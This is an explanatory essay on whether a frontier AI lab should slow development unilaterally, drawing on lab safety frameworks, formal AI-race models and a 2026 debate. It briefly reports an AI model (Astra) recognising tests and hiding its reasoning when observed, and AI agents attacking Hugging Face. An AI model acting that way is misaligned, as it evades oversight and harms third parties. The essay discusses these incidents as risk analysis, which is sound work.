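xAI's 2025 framework puts its limits mostly on the behaviour of finished models. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test. A limit of this kind can hold up a release, but it gives little guidance on whether to start the next training run.

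By contrast, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety.

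In 2025 the charter was still on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI had not yet used the clause. A rival could meet the trigger by its own forecast. Amodei's hunch in February 2026 was one to two years, though he put the odds at only about even. But OpenAI would have to agree that Anthropic shared its values and was ahead. OpenAI also promised only to settle the details case by case, and the clause does not oblige it to slow down for a rival it considers unsafe.

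### A lab two months ahead

Suppose a lab has a model that can automate most AI research, and its closest rival will have a similar one in two months. The lab then discovers that its safeguards are inadequate.

Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, a lab with weak security would have to halt its next training run, unless it used the exception for when a rival is about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. A rival two months from the threshold might well count as crossing it "imminently", so even the old rule would not have guaranteed a long pause.

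Under version 3.4, the lab must first decide whether the model is "highly capable". A model that automates most research but not all of it might not qualify, and then the appendix would require no delay. If the model qualifies, the lab must decide whether the rival will have such a model "soon". If two months counts as soon, the lab's lead creates no duty to delay.

If two months does not count as soon, the lab must delay, and its lead shrinks by a week for every week it waits. Suppose the lab regards any lead of at least a month as significant, so it has one month to fix its safeguards. If the repair takes three weeks, the policy works as intended and the lab resumes while still ahead. If the repair takes six months, the lab may resume after one month with the problem unsolved, once it has justified the decision in a Risk Report and obtained the approvals.

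However, if the rival has strong safeguards and no other competitor is close, the lab must match the rival's safety under Anthropic's rules before it continues, even if that takes all six months and the lab loses its lead. A careful rival can therefore delay the lab for much longer than a careless one.

The outcome would be different under OpenAI's 2025 rules. If the model reached the "Critical" level, the lab would have to halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards, regardless of the size of its lead. If the model reached only the "High" level, the lab would have to withhold its release. When the rival released its model two months later without comparable safeguards, the lab could consider relaxing its own, but only if that added no meaningful risk and left it more protective than the rival.

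## What do formal models of an AI race say about slowing alone?

Anthropic's duty to delay depends partly on how far ahead it is, and a 2013 model supports that link. In that model, the further ahead a lab is, the more safety precautions it can take, and a leader that gives up its lead makes disaster more likely. Later models have different results because they use different assumptions about where the danger comes from and how rivals respond.

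### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, however careful the losing teams were.

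A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it can then expect almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if

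*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety only to Δ/*e* before the follower gains by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, with safety capped at its maximum.

If Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8, the leader can set safety as high as 0.25 without being overtaken. The chance of disaster is then 75 percent. The follower expects 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 if it stays behind and 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If *e* falls to 0.4, the leader can raise safety to 0.5, and both of the follower's options are worth 0.3. Halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 percent without changing either team's capability.

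### Giving a lead away and spending it

The formula gives different answers for a follower that slows down and a leader that does.

| Situation | Δ | *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The follower slows and falls further behind | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| The leader gives away half its lead | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

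A leader gives its lead away if it loses capability relative to its rival without gaining safety, and uses its lead if it spends the time on precautions. At the starting point, the leader is already using its whole lead. Its safety is 0.25, while the follower would need a safety of 0.05 to draw level, and this difference of 0.2 equals the leader's advantage in capability.

Anthropic's six-week training delay was an attempt to use some of its lead to improve safety, since its stated purposes were security and alignment. If the work had achieved nothing, the company would have lost six weeks with no safety benefit. A lab that falls behind because financial caution led it to buy too few chips also loses its lead without that benefit, unless it uses the time for safety.

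Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team does what is best for itself. Their payoffs can also be used to calculate what would happen if the leader bound itself to more safety than Δ/*e* and accepted that it would lose. If the leader promised full safety at the starting point, the follower would overtake it with safety just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to about 20 percent. The leader's payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, so it would make this promise only if it cared about more than its own payoff.

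A smaller promise could raise the risk. If the leader committed to safety of 0.4, the follower would win with 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent. The promise lowers the risk only if it exceeds 0.45. These figures also depend on the follower cutting its safety no further than it must to win. A rival that did not believe in the danger might cut much further.

### More teams and more information

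To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is small, the teams differ little in skill, and cutting corners can easily decide the winner. With *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 69% | 88% |
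| Only its own capability | 81% | 90% |
| Everyone's capability | 79% | 90% |

The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it has a close rival will take more risks to stay ahead. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

Adding teams to the race usually increases the danger because it narrows the gap between the leading teams. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are competing.

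In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more competitors increase the danger. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

A lab that leaves the race altogether reduces the number of teams, but the effect on the leader's average lead depends on which lab leaves. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, the gaps between neighbouring teams are equal on average. If the leader leaves a race of three or more teams, the new leader's average lead over the next team is the same as the old leader's was. If the runner-up leaves instead, the leader's average lead doubles.

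### When a tie is safer than a lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead is safer by assumption, because the teams choose their precautions once and the follower never becomes desperate enough to act first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, two countries compete over a dangerous technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a country can deploy the technology or wait and learn more about it. It can also deploy a weaker version than its knowledge allows, which is less likely to win but safer.

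According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the countries are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard uses the risky technology only once it catches up. In this case, a leader that lets its rival catch up increases the danger, as in the 2013 model.

The result reverses when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. The laggard expects to lose if it waits, so it deploys technology it barely understands. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk to both countries falls. Stafford and colleagues still don't recommend helping laggards as a general policy. They think reducing enmity may be more effective, and doing so never increases the risk in their model.

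They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead of the other. If the most powerful version available has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither country deploys anything until the one behind catches up or one of them masters the technology. If researchers reduce that chance to just under 17 percent, both countries deploy their most powerful version at once, and the overall risk rises. Further improvements then reduce the risk. A lab that uses its lead for safety research should therefore consider whether a partial solution would encourage its rivals to deploy sooner.

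### Will a rival slow down too?

In some models, the fear of catastrophe doesn't hold anyone back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision. If a player would suffer the same disaster whoever caused it, the disaster gives that player no reason to let the other go first.

The result changes if slowing down makes the disaster less likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*.

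If both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but disaster strikes at a rate *λ*, the hazard. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they avoid the hazard. Both firms are therefore better off if they both keep pace with safety when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Since the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate, the effective hazard.

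| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | What a leader can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing | Nothing that leads to lasting joint pacing |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing or pacing | Slow down, at a loss if the rival keeps racing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing | Gain from slowing briefly, even if the rival never does |

In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead earns 0.345 for each unit of its starting profit if it keeps racing. If it slows until the rival catches up, it earns 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and, by their formulas, 0.370 if the rival then starts pacing.

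Slowing alone therefore leaves this leader about 1.5 percent worse off, while successful cooperation leaves it about 7 percent better off. It should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to do the same. The figures come from invented parameters, but they show that slowing down can be in a lab's own interest even without a firm assurance from its rival.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can hide a new model for a time *L* before deploying it, it can race secretly and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. In the middle range, if the hazard can never become too high, the firms can sustain pacing only when *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting embedded evaluators report on their internal progress.

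This result differs from the 2013 finding that knowledge of rivals' capabilities adds danger because the teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and cannot reward each other's restraint. In the newer model, a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down in response, so information can help both of them.

A leader might also offer to share discoveries instead of giving up its lead. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcement because each side keeps to it out of self-interest.

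### One careful lab among three

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab could achieve by slowing alone if its rivals responded only by adjusting their speed. In the model, three equal labs race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab adds a third of the total hazard. One lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning it.

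A month's delay lowers a lab's payoff by 0.25 percent because the reward comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab is less likely to win the prize. A lab that slows alone reduces only the third of the hazard that its own research creates, so it accepts this 2.75 percent loss only if the same delay by every lab would cut total hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. If a common rule delays every lab, no lab's odds of winning fall, and a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

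Gan assumes that the labs start with half of their compute in research and that the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent. The table shows what happens when one lab cuts its research share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

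Even a lab that almost stops its research reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. Its rivals slow down a little in response. If the prize were smaller relative to what a surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, rivals would instead speed up slightly when one lab slowed slightly.

Most of the benefit comes from Gan's assumption that every lab creates its own share of the danger. Even if the rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so in their model a lab that falls behind removes no danger of its own. A stolen or escaped model can do harm even if its developer is in second place, so Gan's assumption is more realistic for those risks.

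However, the labs in Gan's model are all equally careful, so the model leaves out the main safety argument for racing, which is that a more careless lab might otherwise win.

### A simple test for racing

That argument involves four quantities, and a simple inequality relates them. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if a careful lab wins and *b* the higher risk if a careless one does. Racing raises the careful lab's chance of being first by Δ*q*, but the faster race adds a risk *δ* for everyone. Racing lowers the total risk only if

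Δ*q*(*b* − *a*) > *δ*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises the careful lab's chance of being first from 40 to 60 percent, with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20. If the lab holds back, the average risk from the winner is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 16 percent. If it races, that risk falls to 14 percent, so racing fails the test once *δ* exceeds two percentage points.

Treating *a* as fixed would misuse the test. Armstrong and colleagues show why a team in a close race cuts its own precautions. If racing raised the careful lab's risk from 10 to 13 percent, the average risk from the winner would be 15.8 percent, and nearly all of the benefit would be gone. *δ* must therefore include any loss of care that racing causes, both at the careful lab and at its rivals.

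Gan's model gives a rough idea of how hard the test could be to meet. When one lab limits research to 10 percent of its compute, the risk during the race falls by about seven percentage points, so *δ* is 0.07. By Gan's formulas, that lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 19 percent. If the lab that wins the prize is also the one whose care matters, Δ*q* is 0.14. Racing would then reduce the total risk only if a careless winner were about 50 percentage points more dangerous than a careful one. If the race itself were less dangerous, racing would meet the test much more easily.

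### Has anyone measured these quantities?

Nobody appears to have measured any of the four.

The published figures closest to *a* and *b* are forecasts and expert judgements. Gan cites estimates of 75 percent for a full-speed race, from the AI Futures Project, and 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates are for different events over different periods, and none measures the difference in risk between a careful lab and a careless one. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay with an interactive model, has readers set the probability of doom with sliders.

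Researchers can estimate a lab's lead in months, but Δ*q* also depends on how much each month of lead improves the lab's chance of being first. Gan assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan chose this number so that racing labs in the model would spend half of their compute on research, and did not base it on past competition between labs.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing countries, and in its formulas the amount a player loses by pausing alone depends on technological uncertainty. Two equally advanced players have even odds of winning if they make the same choice. If one pauses while the other races, the pausing player's chance falls to 27 percent when uncertainty is 0.15 on the model's scale, but only to 43 percent when it is 0.5. Δ*q* is therefore 0.23 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. With the risks in the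 illustration, the largest acceptable *δ* would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7.

*δ* is the hardest to measure, because it compares the risk from the actual race with the risk the same labs would have created at a slower pace. Gan's seven points depend on an assumed 75 percent risk at full speed and an assumed rate at which safety research reduces it. Incident records could show whether labs skip tests or weaken safeguards when a rival is close, but estimating the probability of catastrophe from those lapses would still take judgement.

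## What are the arguments for and against slowing alone?

Nobody has measured whether racing raises or lowers the total risk, so the dispute depends on premises that people judge very differently. It intensified in October 2026, when the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* on LessWrong. He uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", to mean the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop building AI even if everyone else carries on.

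Alexander's first choice is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If the world can't agree on one, he favors a fallback he calls Plan C. The companies that take alignment seriously would keep their lead until AI is close to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. They would then pause together, use the time their lead gives them for alignment research, and release the result just before a less careful company caught up.

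Häggström thinks companies should stop unconditionally. He compares them to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to advising that driver to slow down a little. Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a single company pausing alone and resuming if nobody joins it. Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy rejects a pause altogether in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

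### Would rivals simply take the lab's place?

While a lab holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Rodriguez (2026) concludes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no lab wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. If everything the lab gave up went to its rivals, the same research would happen elsewhere, perhaps with less care.

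How much goes to rivals depends on what the lab does with its staff and chips. In Irving's version of a pause, the lab stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, but moves the researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. Some would probably leave for a rival, though fewer than after mass layoffs. The lab also defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than finding a definition that every company accepts.

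Chips were so scarce in 2026 that a lab could keep them from its rivals by holding on to them. If it used them to serve more customers, it might take business from other labs, which would then have less revenue but, for a while, more chips free for research. If it rented them to another lab, it would help that lab replace it. Reserving less capacity for financial reasons has a similar effect, because in a sold-out market a competitor will buy the chips the lab leaves.

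Alexander objects that people who want a lab to stop have no plan for what happens if the race continues without it. Irving answers that the objection applies only to the weakest kind of pause. He argues that if the lab resumes training when others fail to join, it loses no more time than the pause lasted. He also doubts that a promise to pause only if others do is always easier to obtain, because the lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

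Irving's own plan has a milder form of the same problem, because the lab must judge whether its rivals have joined before deciding whether to resume. It would help if the lab set a deadline, announcing that it will resume after three months unless certain rivals have stopped comparable training runs. Embedded evaluators could check whether those rivals have stopped.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company stopped for good. But he thinks that one more company or employee stopping could help or hurt, because it may also make a wider pause more likely.

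If rivals would immediately do whatever a lab stopped doing, that would also weaken one of the main arguments against slowing, which is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei gives his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later as a reason for his sense of urgency about those benefits. If rivals fully replaced the lab's work, its slowdown wouldn't delay such cures. The objections that a slowdown by one lab would be futile and that it would delay important benefits therefore can't both be fully true.

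### Does a leading lab pull the others towards safer practice?

Amodei's main reason for running a frontier lab is what he calls a "race to the top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving other companies commercial reasons to copy them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei gives hiring as an example. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

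Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance, despite many mistakes.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the race to superintelligence. He also points out that a company can influence others from second place, and Amodei agrees, though he thinks its influence is weaker there. The race to the top therefore gives a careful lab a reason to stay close to the frontier, but a weaker reason to be first.

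The hiring example comes from Amodei's own experience and doesn't include a comparison with what the other companies would have done anyway. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. But rivals may still adopt a useful practice because of that mistake.

How much a company gives up by adopting a practice probably matters more than who introduced it. A company can publish a risk report or admit outside evaluators without losing many sales, and may attract good recruits. Giving up several months of progress is a much larger sacrifice. If researchers began choosing employers because those companies had slowed down, the race to the top could spread slowdowns too, but Amodei's example doesn't show that it works for sacrifices that large.

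### Does safety research need the newest models?

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

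He now thinks the models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment. Because this argument depends on having these models to study, it also supports having waited to slow down until they existed.

Even if alignment research needs models that can deceive people, slowing in 2023 could have given time for other work. Amodei himself says that society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI, and legislators could have begun that then. Labs could also have worked on securing model weights.

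His account of current models also weakens Anthropic's argument that a lab could no longer do safety research at the frontier if it stopped. The lab would still have its existing models, and if these are an almost endless source of insight, its researchers could learn from them for a long time.

Researchers at a lab that slows alone would eventually miss problems that appear only in newer models. Rodriguez writes that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. Researchers with only an older model might not have seen this. Access to a rival's newest model would solve part of the problem, though outside customers can't examine its weights or how the rival trained it.

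Alexander argues for saving a lead until just before superintelligence, when researchers could have the most advanced AI do much of the alignment work. He expects a month of research then to achieve more than a month now. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander gives a very well executed version of the plan at least a 90 percent chance of working. He started from his 25 percent estimate of overall catastrophe and lowered it by a little more than half, because such a plan would go much better than what he expects to happen in reality. The figure is his judgement and is not backed by independent evidence.

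Habryka answered that he found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks AI might be able to take over the alignment work, but that the plan could still fail because the method doesn't work, the labs carry it out badly, or people do something disastrous with a perfectly aligned AI.

The plan also relies on a company to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping and its next model is most valuable. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, argues instead that AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake when it matters more. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as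 they can, but stresses that any such number is subjective.

A lab can use part of its lead to slow down now and save the rest for later. If it has a six-month lead and uses six weeks now, it keeps about four and a half months. The early weeks are better used for work that takes a long time whatever tools are available, such as building secure data centres or training inspectors, than for research that a stronger AI could soon do faster.

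### Would authoritarian states gain?

Amodei opposes a halt because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely.

The argument about authoritarian states applies more to a country slowing down than to a single company doing so. Suppose the best American lab is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the second-best American lab is seven months ahead. If the first lab stopped for good, the American lead would fall by only two months. It would fall much further if the first lab were far ahead of all the others, or if every American lab slowed down together.

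A lead is also worth little if another state can steal the model that provides it. A lab that pauses to protect its weights could preserve more of its country's advantage than it loses, if the protection works. Delaying a training run to study a model's behaviour doesn't have that benefit.

Lifland accepts that competition with China matters, but he thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, much longer than the American lead. He concludes that holding the lead is not enough and that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research first, to gain time and to show China that the Americans are serious.

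If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Häggström, by contrast, thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its rivals do. Lifland's fallback brings him closer to Amodei, who wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a pause should come before a deal with China.

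A pause by one company would be a weak signal to China if the other American labs did not pause. It might still help show that a pause is technically possible and how outsiders could verify one.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes the difficulties of a deal between countries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Governments can monitor large data centres more easily than algorithmic research, and better algorithms make any chips outside the agreement more useful. An agreement that also allows safety research and sets out when development may continue is more complicated than one that only stops progress, and it might require countries to share sensitive algorithms.

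Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI or unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. He still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would use a good deal of restraint. Some opponents of restraint accept that humanity might need to slow down to survive but offer no way to do it. He says their plan for that case is in effect to die. He wants governments to act now to build the capacity to slow AI development, even if they don't yet know how much to use it.

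Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions whose victory the argument is meant to secure. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he expresses sympathy for labs in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. People outside the United States may reasonably object to a few people in one country deciding who gets full access to the technology. Other countries therefore can't be expected to regard an American lead as protection, though an authoritarian government's victory could still be harmful.

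### Would a pause lead to a faster jump later?

Even if a lab stops training, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. People call this build-up a compute overhang, or just an overhang when it includes unused algorithms. When training resumes, the next model could be much more capable than the last, and society would have had no intermediate models to learn from.

The longer a pause lasts, the more computing capacity builds up during it. If the industry's capacity triples every year, as Amodei guessed, it grows by about 13 percent in six weeks. At that rate it would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years. Nobody should expect that much growth, but the calculation shows why people who want a long pause also want to limit chips.

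Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers, including William Fithian and Wesley Holliday. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop producing chips suitable for training frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but lack operations needed for training. Customers could keep using AI, but the stock of chips for training the next generation of models would stop growing.

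One lab can't impose such a rule, but pausing alone causes less of an overhang. If its rivals keep training, they will release the intermediate models, so the world will have seen them before the lab resumes. An overhang is a problem mainly when the lab was far ahead or when every lab paused at once. In either case, the labs could reduce the jump in capabilities by increasing the size of their training runs gradually afterwards, though competition would tempt them not to.

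Wolajacy fears the opposite outcome and expects a pause to bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest in the field. Investment drives AI progress in the short run, and it depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not return, and AI would advance only as fast as ordinary improvements in chips allowed.

A pause is unlikely to cause both a vast buildup of new chips and a collapse in spending on them. A short pause would probably cause some buildup, because factories would fill existing orders. A long pause might discourage new orders. A pause by one lab would have less of either effect, because investors could move their money to its competitors.

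Katja Grace doubts that humanity would forget to restart AI development. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will have the same reasons to want it. Grace also thinks the harm from slowing too much is tiny compared with the harm from slowing too little. That view depends on the risk of catastrophe being substantial, and on a lost decade being recoverable, unlike extinction.

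### Is a lab responsible for risk that others would add anyway?

Suppose two factories each release enough poison to kill every fish in a river. If either one had stopped, the fish would still have died, so judging each owner only by the difference they made would excuse both. Most people would hold both responsible, so the replacement argument doesn't settle the moral question even where its facts are right.

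Häggström thinks it is an obvious moral principle that people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. He criticises Amodei for proposing longer waiting periods that Anthropic will not adopt unless competitors have to do the same. Mowshowitz also rejects the excuse that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway. He isn't strictly opposed to weighing harms against benefits, and he accepts that a person might have good enough reasons to build it, but he thinks they should not pretend that doing so is innocent.

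Alexander disagrees and offers several comparisons, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils in American politics. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He prefers an agreement in each case, but doesn't think the better side should give in if it can't get one.

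Ben Pace replies with cases in which the supposedly better side creates a new danger. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens builds its own army to do so first, defeat the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens' army or arrest its members too.

Pace's example fits AI better in one respect, because a lab chooses to train each new model and may itself cause the disaster, whereas Ukraine did not choose to be at war. The nuclear comparison fits the question of whether a lab should delete its existing models better than the question of whether it should build a more dangerous one.

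But Pace puts the reader in the position of a government that can arrest both sides. Under current law, a lab deciding whether to slow down has no such authority above it. His example is therefore a good argument for regulating every lab, including those with good intentions, but a less complete guide to what a single lab should do before such regulation exists.

Buterin argues that if everyone reasoned like Alexander's careful companies, each would believe it was on the good side and accelerate to stay ahead of the others, so all of them would move faster. He finds the resulting plan almost identical in practice to the more openly nationalistic case for winning the race. His standard comes from Alexander's own earlier essays, which urged people to use methods that favour the truth rather than just whoever is stronger.

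Alexander replies that he also prefers bargaining, and supports a race only if bargaining fails. Such a rule could work if companies judged each other fairly. Buterin doubts they would, because people on both sides of a conflict often have good reason to think they are right. A lab that continues because its rivals are careless should therefore let someone else judge whether it is more careful.

### Does a lab that warns and continues lose credibility?

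When people warn that AI may soon be able to destroy the world but keep building it at full speed, outsiders may doubt their sincerity. Buterin imagines one asking whether this is "some kind of death cult". A less alarmed observer might conclude that the warnings are advertising. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of using regulation for its own benefit.

A lab can sincerely warn of a danger and still continue if it believes others would take its place and do worse. But that explanation is hard to verify, and a lab that cared only about profit could give it too. Stopping would be better evidence of sincerity because it would cost the lab money.

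The strength of that evidence depends on how often a lab would pause for other reasons. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab has found a serious danger. Suppose also that a lab would pause half the time if it had found one and 5 percent of the time if it had not, perhaps because of technical problems. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, a pause should raise the government's estimate to about 71 percent. If pausing did so little harm to a lab that one without such a finding paused 25 percent of the time, the estimate would rise only to about 33 percent.

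These numbers are invented, but they show why a small delay may persuade few people, especially during a chip shortage, when the lab gives up little by delaying. People would learn even less about safety from a lab that bought fewer chips to avoid bankruptcy. To send a clear warning, a lab would have to publish its evidence and give up more than financial caution alone would explain.

Karnofsky objected in February that a pause would look like a false alarm while the evidence remained ambiguous. By November there was more evidence, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano believes that the attack unfolded much as an attempted AI takeover would, though the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control. A lab that paused now could cite a real incident as well as its own tests.

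Employees can also send a signal by resigning. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit the major labs while raising the alarm obviously have an effect. Alexander worries that a lab with fewer careful employees would do worse alignment research and might be less willing to use its lead for safety. Irving's conditional pause would send a warning while keeping the staff in place, so the company could resume training if the warning failed.

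### Would a slowdown protect the leading labs from competition?

An agreement among the largest labs to train new models more slowly would resemble a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce so they can all earn more. The labs could spend less on research, sell their existing models for longer, and support rules that smaller companies couldn't afford to follow.

Some of the proposals give grounds for this suspicion. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Alexander's Plan C includes a pause that the leading careful companies would negotiate themselves.

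A lab that slows down alone is not part of a cartel, because its competitors can still take its customers. It may give up more than it would under an agreement, which is why a company can be willing to accept a common rule but unwilling to go first. It might take that position because it fears unfair competition or because it wants protection from competition, and observers can't tell which from its support for the rule.

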